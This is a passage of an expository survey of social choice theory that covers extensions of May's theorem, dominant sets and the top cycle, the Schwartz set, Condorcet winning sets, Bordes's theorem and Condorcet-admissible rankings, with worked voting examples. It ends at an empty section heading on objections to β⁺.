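The four conditions become inconsistent almost as soon as the domain includes profiles without a Condorcet winner. Horan and colleagues prove this for strict rankings with at least three voters, at least three alternatives, and at least four of one or the other. The domain need only include the profiles in which raising one alternative on one ballot would create a Condorcet winner. If voters may be indifferent, three voters and three alternatives are enough.

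A profile of four voters with rankings abc, bca, cab and abc shows the conflict. Alternative a beats b by 3 to 1, b beats c by 3 to 1, and a and c tie. Suppose a rule satisfies all four conditions.

A rule that satisfies May's conditions and Nash independence cannot choose a single alternative when every alternative loses to or ties with some other. If it chose only x, there would be some y that beats or ties x. Nash independence would make x the only choice from the pair, but May's theorem requires y to be among the winners.

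It cannot choose c either. If it did, positive responsiveness would make c the only choice after c moved to the top of the first ballot. Nash independence would then make c the only choice from {b, c}, but b and c now tie two votes to two.

The choice set must therefore be {a, b}. By Nash independence, the rule must also choose both when only a and b are available. But a beats b by 3 to 1, so no such rule exists.

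The one exception for strict rankings is three voters and three alternatives, where a rule can return the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise all three alternatives. In such a cycle, if any voter raises an alternative above the one that beats it, the raised alternative becomes the Condorcet winner, so the rule responds as required.

Weakening positive responsiveness removes the inconsistency, but also the argument for Condorcet's principle. If we require only that a chosen alternative stay chosen when it rises on a ballot, and that no new alternative join it, then the rule that returns every alternative ranked first by at least one voter satisfies all the conditions on every profile. For the ballots adbc, bdac and cdab it returns a, b and c, although d beats each of them by two votes to one. The case for the Condorcet winner therefore depends on requiring that one voter's change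 of mind always break a tie.

### Pairwise justifiability

Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2024), in *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas*, reach a similar conclusion from a different condition. They consider rules that always pick one alternative, and let both the ballots and the agenda (the set of available alternatives) change. A rule is pairwise justifiable if, when x and y are available both before and after a change, it switches from x to y only if some alternative has risen relative to x in some voter's ranking.

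Their theorem applies to domains on which a Condorcet winner always exists and which are rich enough to allow certain rearrangements of the ballots. On such a domain, a rule is anonymous, neutral and pairwise justifiable if and only if it elects the Condorcet winner. The result covers profiles drawn from all possible rankings and from single-peaked ones, and voters may be indifferent.

To illustrate the argument with five voters, suppose three prefer y to x and two prefer x to y, but the rule picks x. Move x and y to the top two places on every ballot, keeping their order. Nothing has risen relative to x, so the rule must still pick x. Now swap the names x and y. By neutrality the rule picks y, even though only two voters prefer it to x. Let one of the three who now prefer x to y change to preferring y to x. Nothing has risen relative to y, so the rule must still pick y. But these ballots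 differ from those before the swap at most in the order of the voters and of the alternatives below the top two. Anonymity and pairwise justifiability together rule out picking x in one case and y in the other.

Pairwise justifiability replaces both positive responsiveness and Nash independence. Campbell and Kelly had earlier proved a related theorem whose main condition is that voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Under pairwise justifiability, however, the rule must never return ties, and the condition fails in a cycle when the agenda can vary. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, a Condorcet-consistent rule must pick a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. If it picks a from all three, it must switch to c when b withdraws, even though no voter's ballot has changed. Picking b or c from all three causes the same problem.

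### How far these arguments reach

Both theorems compare rules only on profiles that have a Condorcet winner, where all Condorcet-consistent rules agree. Black's rule and the rule that elects a Condorcet loser whenever there is no Condorcet winner both satisfy the conditions there, so neither theorem gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

Some of the conditions of Horan and colleagues also restrict the choice on other profiles. A rule that follows the majority on pairs and is Nash independent must return at least two alternatives whenever there is no Condorcet winner, by the argument used for the four voters. If it is also Condorcet-consistent, it is strongly Condorcet-consistent. This counts against Black's rule, which elects c alone for the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, although b beats c when a, d and e are removed. But the requirement does not determine which alternatives to return,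 since returning all of them also satisfies it.

Other extensions of May's theorem do select particular rules for cycles. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give axioms for minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. With four voters for abc, three for bca and two for cab, minimax elects a alone. A rule that must return several alternatives in every cycle cannot elect a alone, so choosing between the two approaches depends on whether the size of a majority should count.

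## Dominant sets and the top cycle, 1971 to 1973

May's theorem and its extensions give reasons for electing the Condorcet winner, but they offer little guidance when a majority cycle leaves no such winner. One solution is to choose a group of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside the group, as a Condorcet winner beats all its rivals. The statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician John H. Smith proposed this independently in the early 1970s. Nanson had already used such a group in his 1882 proof, and the economist Benjamin Ward had described one in 1961.

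A dominant set is a non-empty set X of alternatives with

g(x,y) > 0 for every x in X and every y outside X.

Each member of a dominant set beats every outsider, but the members need not beat one another. The set A of all alternatives is always dominant because it has no outsiders. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, the set {a,b,c,d} is also dominant because all four beat e, but {b,c} is not dominant because b loses to a. The top cycle, TC(R), is the smallest dominant set.

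### Good's definition

In *A Note on Condorcet Sets*, Good (1971) considered an odd number of voters choosing among political platforms, so there were no ties. C. J. Goetz had suggested the name "Condorcet set" for any dominant set. Good objected that a profile can have several dominant sets. If a beats b and c, and b beats c, then {a}, {a,b} and {a,b,c} are all dominant.

Good tried adding conditions to single out one dominant set. One condition is that every member must lose to some other member. If a, b and c form a cycle and all beat d, then both {a,b,c} and {a,b,c,d} satisfy it. Also requiring every member to beat some other member excludes {a,b,c,d}, since d beats nobody, but more than one set can still qualify when there are two cycles, one above the other. For example, if three voters have the rankings abcdef, cabfde and bcaefd, then a, b and c form one cycle, d, e and f form another,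 and every voter prefers each of the first three to each of the last three. Both {a,b,c} and the whole set satisfy the two conditions. The conditions have another flaw, which Good did not mention. If there is a Condorcet winner, no dominant set satisfies them, because every dominant set contains the winner and the winner loses to nobody.

In the end, Good instead defined a Condorcet set as a dominant set S with no proper subset that beats the rest of S. Such a subset would also beat everything outside S, since all members of S do, so it would be a smaller dominant set. Good's set is therefore the minimal dominant set, or top cycle. Later authors reinvented it several times, so it is also called the Good set, the Smith set and GETCHA.

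### Existence and uniqueness

Of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Suppose X and Y are dominant and neither contains the other. Then some x belongs to X but not Y, and some y belongs to Y but not X. Because X is dominant, x beats y, and because Y is dominant, y beats x, which is a contradiction. The dominant sets therefore form a chain, and since A is dominant and finite, the chain has exactly one smallest member.

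Good proves uniqueness slightly differently. If two distinct minimal dominant sets had no common member, each would beat the other, which is impossible. If they overlapped, their common members would beat the rest of both sets, so the two sets could not both be minimal.

The length of the chain depends on the majority relation. If the majorities follow the ranking abcde, there are five dominant sets: {a}, {a,b}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,c,d} and A. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae there are only two, {a,b,c,d} and A, because a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. Any set that contains some but not all of these four has a member that loses to one of the four outside the set.

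Good's proof that a minimal dominant set exists starts with A and, as long as the current set is not minimal, removes an alternative that beats nothing else in it. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, this removes e and stops. The proof has a gap, because a set that is not minimal need not contain such an alternative. In Good's own example of two cycles, the whole set of six is not minimal, yet each alternative beats at least one other, so there is nothing to remove.

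Removing a whole group at once fixes the problem. If the current dominant set S is not minimal, some proper subset X of S beats all the rest of S. The procedure then removes everything in S outside X. The members of X also beat everything removed earlier, so X is dominant. Each step makes the set smaller, so the process ends with a minimal set. In the example with two cycles, it removes d, e and f together.

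The set {x} is dominant exactly when x beats every other alternative, and no non-empty set is smaller than {x}. So TC(R) = {x} if and only if x is the Condorcet winner, which means the top cycle is strongly Condorcet-consistent.

Good also considered stronger majorities, requiring at least a share p > 1/2 of the voters to prefer each member of the set to each outsider. The uniqueness proof still works, because two opposing groups cannot both contain more than half of the voters. Raising p never shrinks the smallest set, since any set that meets the stricter requirement also meets the weaker one. In the nine-voter profile from the discussion of Black's rule, a, b and c form a cycle and each beats d and e by only 5 to 4, so the top cycle is {a,b,c}. With p = 2/3, the smallest set is A.

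### Smith's criterion

Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, mainly studied points systems and runoffs, but also generalised Condorcet's principle. If the alternatives can be divided into two groups so that every member of the first beats every member of the second, the voting procedure must rank the whole first group above the whole second group. When the first group has only one member, this is Condorcet's principle. When the second group has only one member, the procedure must rank that member, a Condorcet loser, last.

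Smith's criterion concerns rankings and applies to every dominant set, whereas Good looked for the smallest one. In the example with two cycles, the criterion requires a, b and c to come before d, e and f, but allows any order within each group. When a rule returns only a choice set, the corresponding requirement is that this set lie inside every dominant set. Because the dominant sets are nested, it is enough for the choice set to lie inside the smallest one. Fishburn stated the requirement in this form in 1977 and named it after Smith. A rule that satisfies it is now called Smith-consistent.

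### Chains of majority wins

The top cycle has an equivalent definition without dominant sets. An alternative x reaches y if there is a chain from x to y in which each alternative weakly beats the next. The top cycle consists of the alternatives that reach every other alternative.

Every member of the top cycle beats every outsider, so no outsider weakly beats a member. A chain that starts outside the top cycle therefore can never enter it.

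For the converse, let x be a member of the top cycle and suppose the set Z of alternatives that x does not reach is nonempty. If w is x or an alternative that x reaches, and z is in Z, then w does not weakly beat z, since otherwise x would reach z. So z beats w. This holds for every such pair, so Z is a dominant set that does not contain x. But every dominant set contains the top cycle, and therefore x, which is a contradiction.

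In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, alternative d directly beats only a and e. It belongs to the top cycle because it also reaches b and c indirectly: d beats a, a beats b, and b beats c. This is a weak claim to win, since d loses to both b and c.

Chains may include ties. With the four ballots abc, bca, cab and abc, a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c. Alternative c reaches b through a, so the top cycle is {a,b,c}. If chains could use only strict wins, only a would reach both other alternatives, and the resulting set would be {a}. This is the Schwartz set, which differs from the top cycle only when there are majority ties.

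### Computing the top cycle

Suppose the top cycle has k members. Each of them beats all m − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders, of which there are m − k − 1. Every member therefore has more wins than any outsider, and the alternatives with the most wins must belong to the top cycle. Brandt and colleagues use this fact to give a fast algorithm:

1. Start with the set S of alternatives that have the most wins.
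2. Add every alternative that some member of S does not beat.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

The algorithm never adds an alternative from outside the top cycle, because members of the top cycle beat all such alternatives. When it stops, every member of S beats everything outside S, so S is dominant and must contain the whole top cycle. S is therefore the top cycle.

In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, b and c each win 3 pairwise majority comparisons, a and d each win 2, and e wins none.

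| Step | Set S | Alternatives that some member does not beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b,c} | a, which beats b |
| 2 | {a,b,c} | d, which beats a |
| 3 | {a,b,c,d} | none |

The top cycle is {a,b,c,d}. The algorithm examines each pair of alternatives only a fixed number of times, so its running time is linear in the size of the majority relation, which has m(m − 1)/2 pairs for m alternatives. Doubling the number of alternatives roughly quadruples the running time.

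When there are no ties, the number of wins of each alternative is enough to determine the top cycle. Any k alternatives have k(k − 1)/2 wins among themselves and at most k(m − k) wins against the others. They reach this maximum exactly when they form a dominant set. We can therefore list the alternatives from most wins to fewest and find the first k at which the running total equals k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k). In the example, the running totals are 3, 6, 8 and 10, and the required totals are 4, 7, 9 and 10, so they first agree at k = 4.

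### Possible sizes

With an odd number of voters, a top cycle never has exactly two members. If it were {x, y}, one would beat the other, say x beats y. Since x would also beat every alternative outside the set, it would be the Condorcet winner and the top cycle would be {x}.

Kelly (2017), in *Range results for some social choice correspondences*, shows that with any odd number of voters from three upwards, the top cycle can have any size from 1 to m except 2. Size 1 needs only a Condorcet winner. The ballots abc, cab and bca give size 3. Inserting a new alternative directly below a member y of the cycle on every ballot increases the size by one, because y beats the new alternative, which in turn beats whatever y beat. For example, inserting d below c gives abcd, cdab and bcda, whose top cycle has four members. Any alternatives that should stay outside the top cycle go at the bottom of every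 ballot. Further voters can be added in pairs with opposite rankings, which leaves all the margins unchanged.

With an even number of voters, the top cycle can have any size, including two. Suppose one voter ranks the chosen alternatives in some order and another ranks them in the reverse order, and both place the remaining alternatives below in the same order. The chosen alternatives then all tie with one another and beat the rest, so they form the top cycle. For example, the ballots abc and bac give the top cycle {a,b}.

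The restriction on size comes from the majority relation, and other rules have different restrictions. Copeland's rule returns two alternatives for the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae. But with four alternatives and an odd number of voters, it can never return all four, because they would need equal numbers of pairwise wins, and six wins cannot be divided equally among four alternatives.

### From weak to full Condorcet consistency

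The top cycle can be an upper or a lower bound on the choice set, and the two bounds have different consequences for Condorcet consistency.

The Smith-consistent rules are the refinements of the top cycle, meaning the rules that always choose from inside it. Like every refinement of a Condorcet-consistent rule, they are Condorcet-consistent. They also never return a Condorcet loser when there are at least two alternatives, because the alternatives other than the loser form a dominant set. But a Condorcet-consistent rule need not be Smith-consistent. For the nine voters above, Black's rule elects d, although the top cycle is {a,b,c}. Deleting all alternatives outside the top cycle from the ballots before applying such a rule makes it Smith-consistent. In the example, the Borda scores become 10 for a, 9 for b and 8 for c, so Black's rule elects a.

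A dominant set rule is an SCC that always returns a dominant set, though not necessarily the smallest. Its choice set contains the top cycle, and therefore the Condorcet winner if there is one, so every dominant set rule is weakly Condorcet-consistent. It may not be Condorcet-consistent, because it can return other alternatives along with the winner. A dominant set rule that is Condorcet-consistent is also strongly Condorcet-consistent, because a single alternative forms a dominant set only if it is the Condorcet winner.

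A rule that always includes the top cycle need not be a dominant set rule. For the ballots abc, abc and cab, consider the rule that returns the top cycle together with every alternative that some voter ranks first. It returns {a,c}, which is not a dominant set because b beats c by two votes to one. Dominant set rules are thus a narrower family, and Brandt and Lederer show that, under mild conditions, every pairwise rule that gives voters no incentive to misreport is a dominant set rule.

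The top cycle is the only rule that is both Smith-consistent and a dominant set rule. It is the smallest dominant set, so any dominant choice set inside it must equal it. The profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae has no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency allows all 31 non-empty choice sets. A Smith-consistent rule may choose any of the 15 non-empty subsets of {a,b,c,d}, while a dominant set rule may choose only {a,b,c,d} or A.

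The table compares four dominant set rules. The second column gives their choice sets for this profile, and the third gives them for a profile in which every voter submits abcde.

| Rule | Cycle at the top | Unanimous abcde | Weakly Condorcet-consistent | Condorcet-consistent | Smith-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return A | A | A | yes | no | no |
| Return everything except a Condorcet loser | {a,b,c,d} | {a,b,c,d} | yes | no | no |
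| Condorcet rule | A | {a} | yes | yes | no |
| Top cycle | {a,b,c,d} | {a} | yes | yes | yes |

The rule that drops only a Condorcet loser is hardly more selective than returning every alternative, but it leads to another description of the top cycle. Brandt and colleagues define a set as stable under this rule if each outsider would be the Condorcet loser of the set formed by adding it alone. A set is stable exactly when every member beats every outsider, so the smallest stable set is the top cycle.

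The Condorcet rule is the least selective Condorcet-consistent rule, because an SCC is Condorcet-consistent if and only if it refines the Condorcet rule. When there is a Condorcet winner, the SCC and the Condorcet rule must both return only that winner. When there is none, the Condorcet rule returns all of A, so any choice set is a subset of it. As the table shows, neither the Condorcet rule nor the rule that drops the loser refines the other.

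When a profile has no Condorcet winner, the Condorcet rule returns every alternative, however small the disagreement. If three alternatives form a majority cycle and every voter ranks the other 97 below them, the top cycle contains only those three, while the Condorcet rule returns all 100. Good and Smith's idea extends majority rule to such cases by using the comparisons that majorities settle, which is a strong reason to prefer it to the Condorcet rule.

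### Dominating sets and Condorcet winning sets

In a dominant set, every member beats every outsider. Two other definitions are weaker. In a dominating set, as graph theory uses the term, each outsider loses to at least one member, and different outsiders may lose to different members. In a Condorcet winning set, for each outsider y, a majority of voters prefer at least one member to y, though they need not all prefer the same member.

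Every dominant set is a dominating set, and every dominating set is a Condorcet winning set. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, {b,c} is a dominating set, since c beats a and both beat d and e, although it is not dominant. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, in *Condorcet Winning Sets*, who introduced the last of the three notions, give a pair of profiles that separates it from the second:

- abcd, cdba, dabc
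- acdb, bcda, dabc

The two profiles have the same majority margins, and d beats both a and b by two votes to one, so {a,b} is not a dominating set in either. In the second profile, the first voter prefers a to d and the second prefers b to d. Two of the three voters prefer some member of {a,b} to d, and all three prefer some member to c, so {a,b} is a Condorcet winning set. In the first profile, only one voter prefers a or b to d, so {a,b} is not one. Pairwise rules depend only on the margins, so none can distinguish the two profiles.

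A Condorcet winning set need not contain the Condorcet winner. In a small case of another example by Elkind and colleagues, three voters submit acb, two submit bca and three submit cab. The Condorcet winner is c, which beats a by 5 to 3 and b by 6 to 2. But the three acb voters prefer a to c and the two bca voters prefer b to c, so five of the eight voters prefer some member of {a,b} to c. The set {a,b} is therefore a Condorcet winning set, even though b is the Condorcet loser. It is also minimal, because neither {a} nor {b} is a Condorcet winning set. Since {c} is minimal too, a rule that returned every alternative in some minimal Condorcet winning set would return all three.

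Smallest Condorcet winning sets are also not unique. In the cycle abc, cab, bca, any two of the three alternatives form a smallest Condorcet winning set, so no anonymous and neutral rule can always return such a set. The notion is better suited to choosing a committee or a shortlist, where it matters that most voters find something they like, than to extending Condorcet's principle.

Small Condorcet winning sets always exist, whereas the top cycle may contain every alternative. With an odd number of voters, some alternative beats at least half of the others. Selecting it, setting aside everything it beats, and repeating with what remains produces a dominating set, which is also a Condorcet winning set. For 1,000 alternatives, this set has at most nine members. The number needed for a dominating set can grow without limit as the number of alternatives increases, but Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025),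 in *A Few Good Choices*, proved that every election has a Condorcet winning set with at most five members. Earlier work had implied a bound of 32, which *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) reduced to six.

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof. They represent each voter's ranking as a line from 0 to 1, with the worst alternative at the left, and give each alternative a segment as long as its probability in a lottery over the alternatives. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, a voter rates an alternative highly if its segment begins above t.

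1. A fixed-point theorem shows that some lottery keeps the share of voters who rate any given alternative highly to at most 1 − t.
2. Draw five alternatives independently from this lottery. For each voter, the stretch of each drawn alternative ends above t with probability at least 1 − t. The probability that none of the five does so is at most t⁵. Some selection of five therefore leaves at most a share t⁵ of voters without such an alternative.
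3. Consider a voter who has such an alternative and who prefers an outsider to all five. The outsider's stretch lies further to the right and begins above t, so the voter rates it highly.

The voters who prefer a given outsider to all five therefore make up at most 1 − t + t⁵ of the electorate. At t ≈ 0.669 this bound is about 0.465, which is less than half. With four draws, the same argument gives a bound of about 0.528 at best, which is not enough.

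Two members do not always suffice, as Elkind and colleagues prove with an example of 15 voters and 15 alternatives. The alternatives form three groups of five, X, Y and Z, and the voters form three blocks of five. The blocks rank the groups in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Within each group, the five voters of a block rank its alternatives in a five-step cycle.

If both selected alternatives are in X, the ten voters in the second and third blocks prefer everything in Z to them. If one is in X and the other in Y, the alternative immediately before the selected member of X in the cycle is preferred to both by eight voters. Of the other seven, three prefer the member of X to it and five prefer the member of Y, with one voter in both groups. The remaining cases are the same by symmetry, so every Condorcet winning set has at least three members. Christian Geist later found an example with six voters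 and six alternatives by computer search, and showed that there is none smaller.

Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, report that the best known bound on the size of the Condorcet winning set every election must have is five, and that the conjectured answer is three. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* describes the open problem of finding an election in which no three alternatives form such a set, which nobody has yet done.

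## Majority ties and the reasons given for choosing the top cycle, 1972 to 1979 and after

Several descriptions of the top cycle pick out the same set when there are no majority ties, but can pick out different sets when there are. Consider an example with two voters, one of whom ranks the alternatives cab and the other abc. Both prefer a to b, so a beats b. They disagree about the other two pairs, so b ties with c and c ties with a.

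There is no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency allows any choice set. The top cycle is {a,b,c}, because c ties with both a and b and so no smaller set can be dominant. It includes b even though both voters prefer a to b. The weak Condorcet winners are a and c, since nothing beats either of them, but only a beats another alternative. Each of the choice sets {a,b,c}, {a,c} and {a} has had defenders.

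### The Schwartz set

In 1972 Thomas Schwartz relaxed the definition of a dominant set, requiring only that no outsider beat a member, rather than that every member beat every outsider. We can call a non-empty set with this property undominated. In the two-voter profile both {a} and {c} are undominated, so undominated sets, unlike dominant sets, need not be nested, and there can be several minimal ones. The Schwartz set is the union of the minimal undominated sets, which here is {a,c}.

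Rajat Deb gave an equivalent definition of the Schwartz set in 1977. An alternative x strictly reaches y if a chain leads from x to y in which each alternative beats the next. This relation is the transitive closure of "beats". An alternative x belongs to the Schwartz set if and only if x strictly reaches every alternative that strictly reaches x.

To see why, let U(x) consist of x and everything that strictly reaches x. No outsider beats a member of U(x), since it would then reach x too. Any undominated set that contains x must contain all of U(x), so x is in the Schwartz set exactly when U(x) is a minimal undominated set. If x fails to reach some y in U(x), then U(y) is a smaller undominated set inside U(x), without x. If x reaches every y in U(x), then each U(y) contains x and hence all of U(x), so U(x) has no smaller undominated subset.

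Replacing "beats" by "weakly beats" in Deb's definition gives the top cycle, as Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein point out in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*. In the two-voter profile, b ties with c and c ties with a, so b reaches a and is in the top cycle. But b beats nothing, so it has no strict chain to a.

The Schwartz set always lies inside the top cycle. If a minimal undominated set X contained an alternative outside the top cycle, X would have to contain the whole top cycle, because every member of the top cycle beats that alternative. But the top cycle is undominated and would be smaller than X, so X would not be minimal. The Schwartz set is therefore Smith-consistent and Condorcet-consistent. It is not strongly Condorcet-consistent, since for the ballots abc, bca, cab and abc it returns {a} although a only ties with c.

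### Choosing the weak Condorcet winners

A more direct response to ties is to apply Condorcet's principle to weak Condorcet winners. Fishburn distinguished three versions, which apply only when at least one weak Condorcet winner exists. The inclusive principle requires a rule to choose every weak Condorcet winner, the exclusive principle allows it to choose only weak Condorcet winners, and the strict principle requires both. For the ballots cab and abc, the strict principle requires {a,c}.

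*An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) uses "Condorcet-consistent" for rules that obey the strict principle, and characterises the whole class. Its main condition, top consistency, does not mention majorities. It uses a test that moves an alternative and a rival to the top two places on every ballot, keeping their relative order. The alternative passes if, for every rival, the rule then chooses it, alone or with others. If any alternatives pass, top consistency requires the rule to choose exactly those from the original ballots.

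The other four axioms concern only the ballots that result from such moves. Three are versions of anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, and the fourth requires the rule to choose at least one of the two alternatives at the top. Together they imply majority rule between those two, much as in May's theorem. An alternative then passes the test exactly when no other alternative beats it, so top consistency extends the result to all profiles. None of the five axioms is redundant.

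Every scoring rule violates top consistency. In Osborne's profile of three bac ballots and two acb ballots, Borda's rule elects a. If b and either a or c are moved to the top of every ballot, b wins by 8 points to 7. So b passes the test, and a and c fail it because each loses to b. Top consistency therefore requires the rule to choose {b}.

The strict principle settles many profiles that ordinary Condorcet consistency leaves open, and it uses only pairwise majorities. But it can favour a very weak candidate. Barberà and Bossert give an example with six voters, whose ballots are abcd, abcd, acdb, cdba, dbca and dbca. Alternative a ties with each of the others three to three, while b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, all four to two. Since a is the only weak Condorcet winner, the strict principle requires choosing only a. Yet half the voters rank a last, and a is also the only weak Condorcet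 loser, meaning the only alternative that beats no other.

A requirement to choose only weak winners and never weak losers would therefore contradict itself. The problem can also arise in ordinary profiles. If half the voters submit some ranking and the other half submit its reverse, every alternative is both a weak winner and a weak loser.

Minimax satisfies the strict principle. In the six-voter example it elects a, whose worst result is a tie, while every other alternative loses to at least one other. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, also list Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Nanson's rules as satisfying the principle, but with the definitions used here all three return {a,b,c,d} for these ballots. Under Kemeny's rule, a can take any place in a best ranking without changing the ranking's score. Under Dodgson's, each alternative needs three swaps,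 and under Nanson's, each has a Borda score of 9.

### Intermediate Condorcet winners

Barberà and Bossert avoid the contradiction by requiring slightly more of a winner. An intermediate Condorcet winner loses to no alternative and beats at least one. An intermediate Condorcet loser beats no alternative and loses to at least one, so no alternative can be both. Their conditions require a rule to choose only intermediate winners when there are any, and never to choose an intermediate loser.

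For the ballots cab and abc, this gives {a}. The six-voter example has no intermediate winners or losers, so the choice remains open. Barberà and Bossert prove that an intermediate winner exists unless all alternatives tie or the majorities form a cycle. The table compares the notions.

| Ballots | Top cycle | Schwartz set | Weak Condorcet winners | Intermediate Condorcet winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
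| cab, abc | {a,b,c} | {a,c} | a, c | a |
| abc, cba | {a,b,c} | {a,b,c} | a, b, c | none |
| abc, bca, cab, abc | {a,b,c} | {a} | a | a |
| abcd, abcd, acdb, cdba, dbca, dbca | {a,b,c,d} | {a,b,c,d} | a | none |

Intermediate winners have their own drawback. With the ballots acbd and bacd, a and b tie and both are intermediate winners, but b qualifies only because it beats d, which both voters rank last. If d withdrew, b would tie with a and c and would no longer qualify.

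Barberà and Bossert therefore also consider keeping only the intermediate winners with the most wins. This removes b here, since a beats two alternatives and b only one, and an alternative that everyone ranks last can no longer affect the result. But an alternative can now drop out even though no voter has changed how they rank it against any other. With the ballots acbd and bdac, a and b have one win each, so both remain. If the first voter raises b above c, b has two wins and a drops out. Barberà and Bossert see no obvious reason to prefer one version to the other.

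Both versions exclude any alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative, whereas the top cycle can include them. But neither version determines which alternatives to choose when a cycle leaves no intermediate winner. For such profiles, Barberà and Bossert propose removing intermediate losers repeatedly and then applying any other rule to those that remain.

### Bordes's theorem

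The case for returning the whole top cycle, including alternatives like b in the two-voter profile, comes from choice theory, which studies how choices from different sets of options should fit together. With the ballots fixed, let C(S) be the set of alternatives that a rule chooses from each non-empty subset S of A. The usual standard for a rational individual is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires C(B) = C(S) ∩ B whenever B is a subset of S that contains at least one member of C(S).

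Half of this equation is a contraction condition, which requires anything in B that is chosen from S to be chosen from B as well. No rule that decides pairs by majority can satisfy it. The rankings abc, cab and bca produce a majority cycle, so whatever the rule chooses from {a,b,c} loses to another alternative when only those two are available.

The economist Georges Bordes therefore kept the other half in 1976. This is the expansion condition β⁺:

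if B ⊆ S and C(S) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then C(B) ⊆ C(S).

In words, if the choice from a large set S includes any member of B, it must include everything that the rule would choose from B alone. The idea is that if the rule chooses y from B when x is available, y is at least as good as x. So if x is good enough to be chosen from S, so is y.

Bordes's theorem states that, among rules that decide pairs by majority, the top cycle is the finest that satisfies β⁺. That is, the top cycle satisfies the condition and refines every other such rule that does. Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, give a short proof in terms of preference relations. It can also go through dominant sets:

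1. Suppose a rule satisfies β⁺ and x is in C(S). If some y in S weakly beats x, majority rule includes y in the choice from {x,y}, and β⁺ then puts y in C(S). So no alternative outside C(S) weakly beats a member, which means that every member beats every outsider. C(S) is therefore a dominant set and contains the top cycle of S.
2. The top cycle itself satisfies β⁺. Suppose x is in B and in the top cycle of S, and y is in the top cycle of B. Then y reaches x by a chain within B, and x reaches everything in S, so y reaches everything in S and belongs to its top cycle.

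For the ballots cab and abc, a rule that chooses a must also choose c, which ties with a, and then b, which ties with c. A rule that chooses b must also choose a, which beats b, and then c.

β⁺ does not single out the top cycle without the requirement to be as fine as possible. The Condorcet rule, applied to each available set, also satisfies β⁺, because a Condorcet winner of S remains one in every subset that contains it, and otherwise the rule returns all of S. So β⁺ prevents choice sets from being too small, and the requirement of fineness prevents them from being too large.

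Brandt and Dong's version of the theorem allows the group's preferences to depend on which alternatives are available. In the two-voter example, the group strictly prefers a to b when only those two are available. Adding c creates a chain from b to a, which makes the group indifferent between them. In general, adding alternatives can cancel a strict preference, but removing them never can. Christopher Tyson showed in 2008 that a choice function satisfies β⁺ exactly when it always selects the best alternatives according to transitive preferences with this property.

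### Other consistency conditions

Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, weaken the axiom of revealed preference differently. They require only that if a rule chooses x and rejects y in one situation, it never chooses y and rejects x in another. Cyclic choices from pairs can satisfy this condition. With some further axioms, the choice from every set must be the top cycle of a fixed tournament. Brandt and Lederer explain that two contraction conditions take the place of fineness in Bordes's theorem when there are no majority ties. Brandt and Nicolas Houy separately published further characterisations based on choice consistency in 2011.

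Brandt and Harrenstein study Nash independence, a condition used in extensions of May's theorem, which requires that withdrawing unchosen alternatives leave the choice unchanged. The top cycle satisfies it, but no rule that obeys Fishburn's strict principle does. In their example, three voters rank the alternatives acb, two rank them bac and one ranks them cba. Alternative a beats c by five to one and ties with b, while c beats b by four to two. Since a is the only weak Condorcet winner, a rule that obeys the strict principle must return {a}. If c withdraws, a and b tie and such a rule must return both.

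The same ballots show that the Schwartz set violates the condition, as does any rule that chooses only intermediate winners and decides pairs by majority. The top cycle avoids the problem by returning {a,b,c} at the start. Since c is then among the winners, the condition allows its withdrawal to change the choice. This supports the top cycle over those three competing rules, but not over every rule that chooses a smaller set. Brandt and Harrenstein note that the minimal covering set and the essential set, which are more selective, also satisfy the condition.

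### Condorcet-admissible rankings

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, derive the top cycle from rankings. Assuming no ties, they ask which rankings of all the alternatives a supporter of majority rule could defend when the majorities form a cycle. A ranking is Condorcet-admissible if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and at least one more.

These are exactly the rankings in which each alternative beats the one directly below it. The swapping argument used for Kemeny's rule rules out all others. Conversely, if each alternative beats the next, only that ranking agrees with the majority on all those neighbouring pairs, so no other can improve on it.

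The top alternative of an admissible ranking reaches all the others, so it belongs to the top cycle. Nehring and colleagues show that every member of the top cycle also comes first in some admissible ranking. In the profile with rankings abcde, cdabe and bcdae, the admissible rankings are abcde, bcdae, cdabe, cabde and dabce. Each of a, b, c and d comes first in at least one of them.

They also show that the admissible rankings are those that can result from taking the pairs in some order and settling each by majority, unless earlier decisions have already determined its order. For example, dabce can result from settling d over a, then a over b, then b over c. These decisions place d above c, so the unanimous vote for c over d has no effect.

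Only members of the top cycle come first in an admissible ranking, so this argument supports choosing from inside the top cycle. It does not support returning all of its members, and Nehring and colleagues do not regard all admissible outcomes as equally satisfactory. The ranking bcdae overrides only the majority for a over b, while dabce overrides three majorities, one of them unanimous. In Bordes's argument, β⁺ requires the choice set to contain the top cycle but allows it to be larger. Someone who accepts both arguments must choose exactly the top cycle when there are no ties.

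### Objections to β⁺

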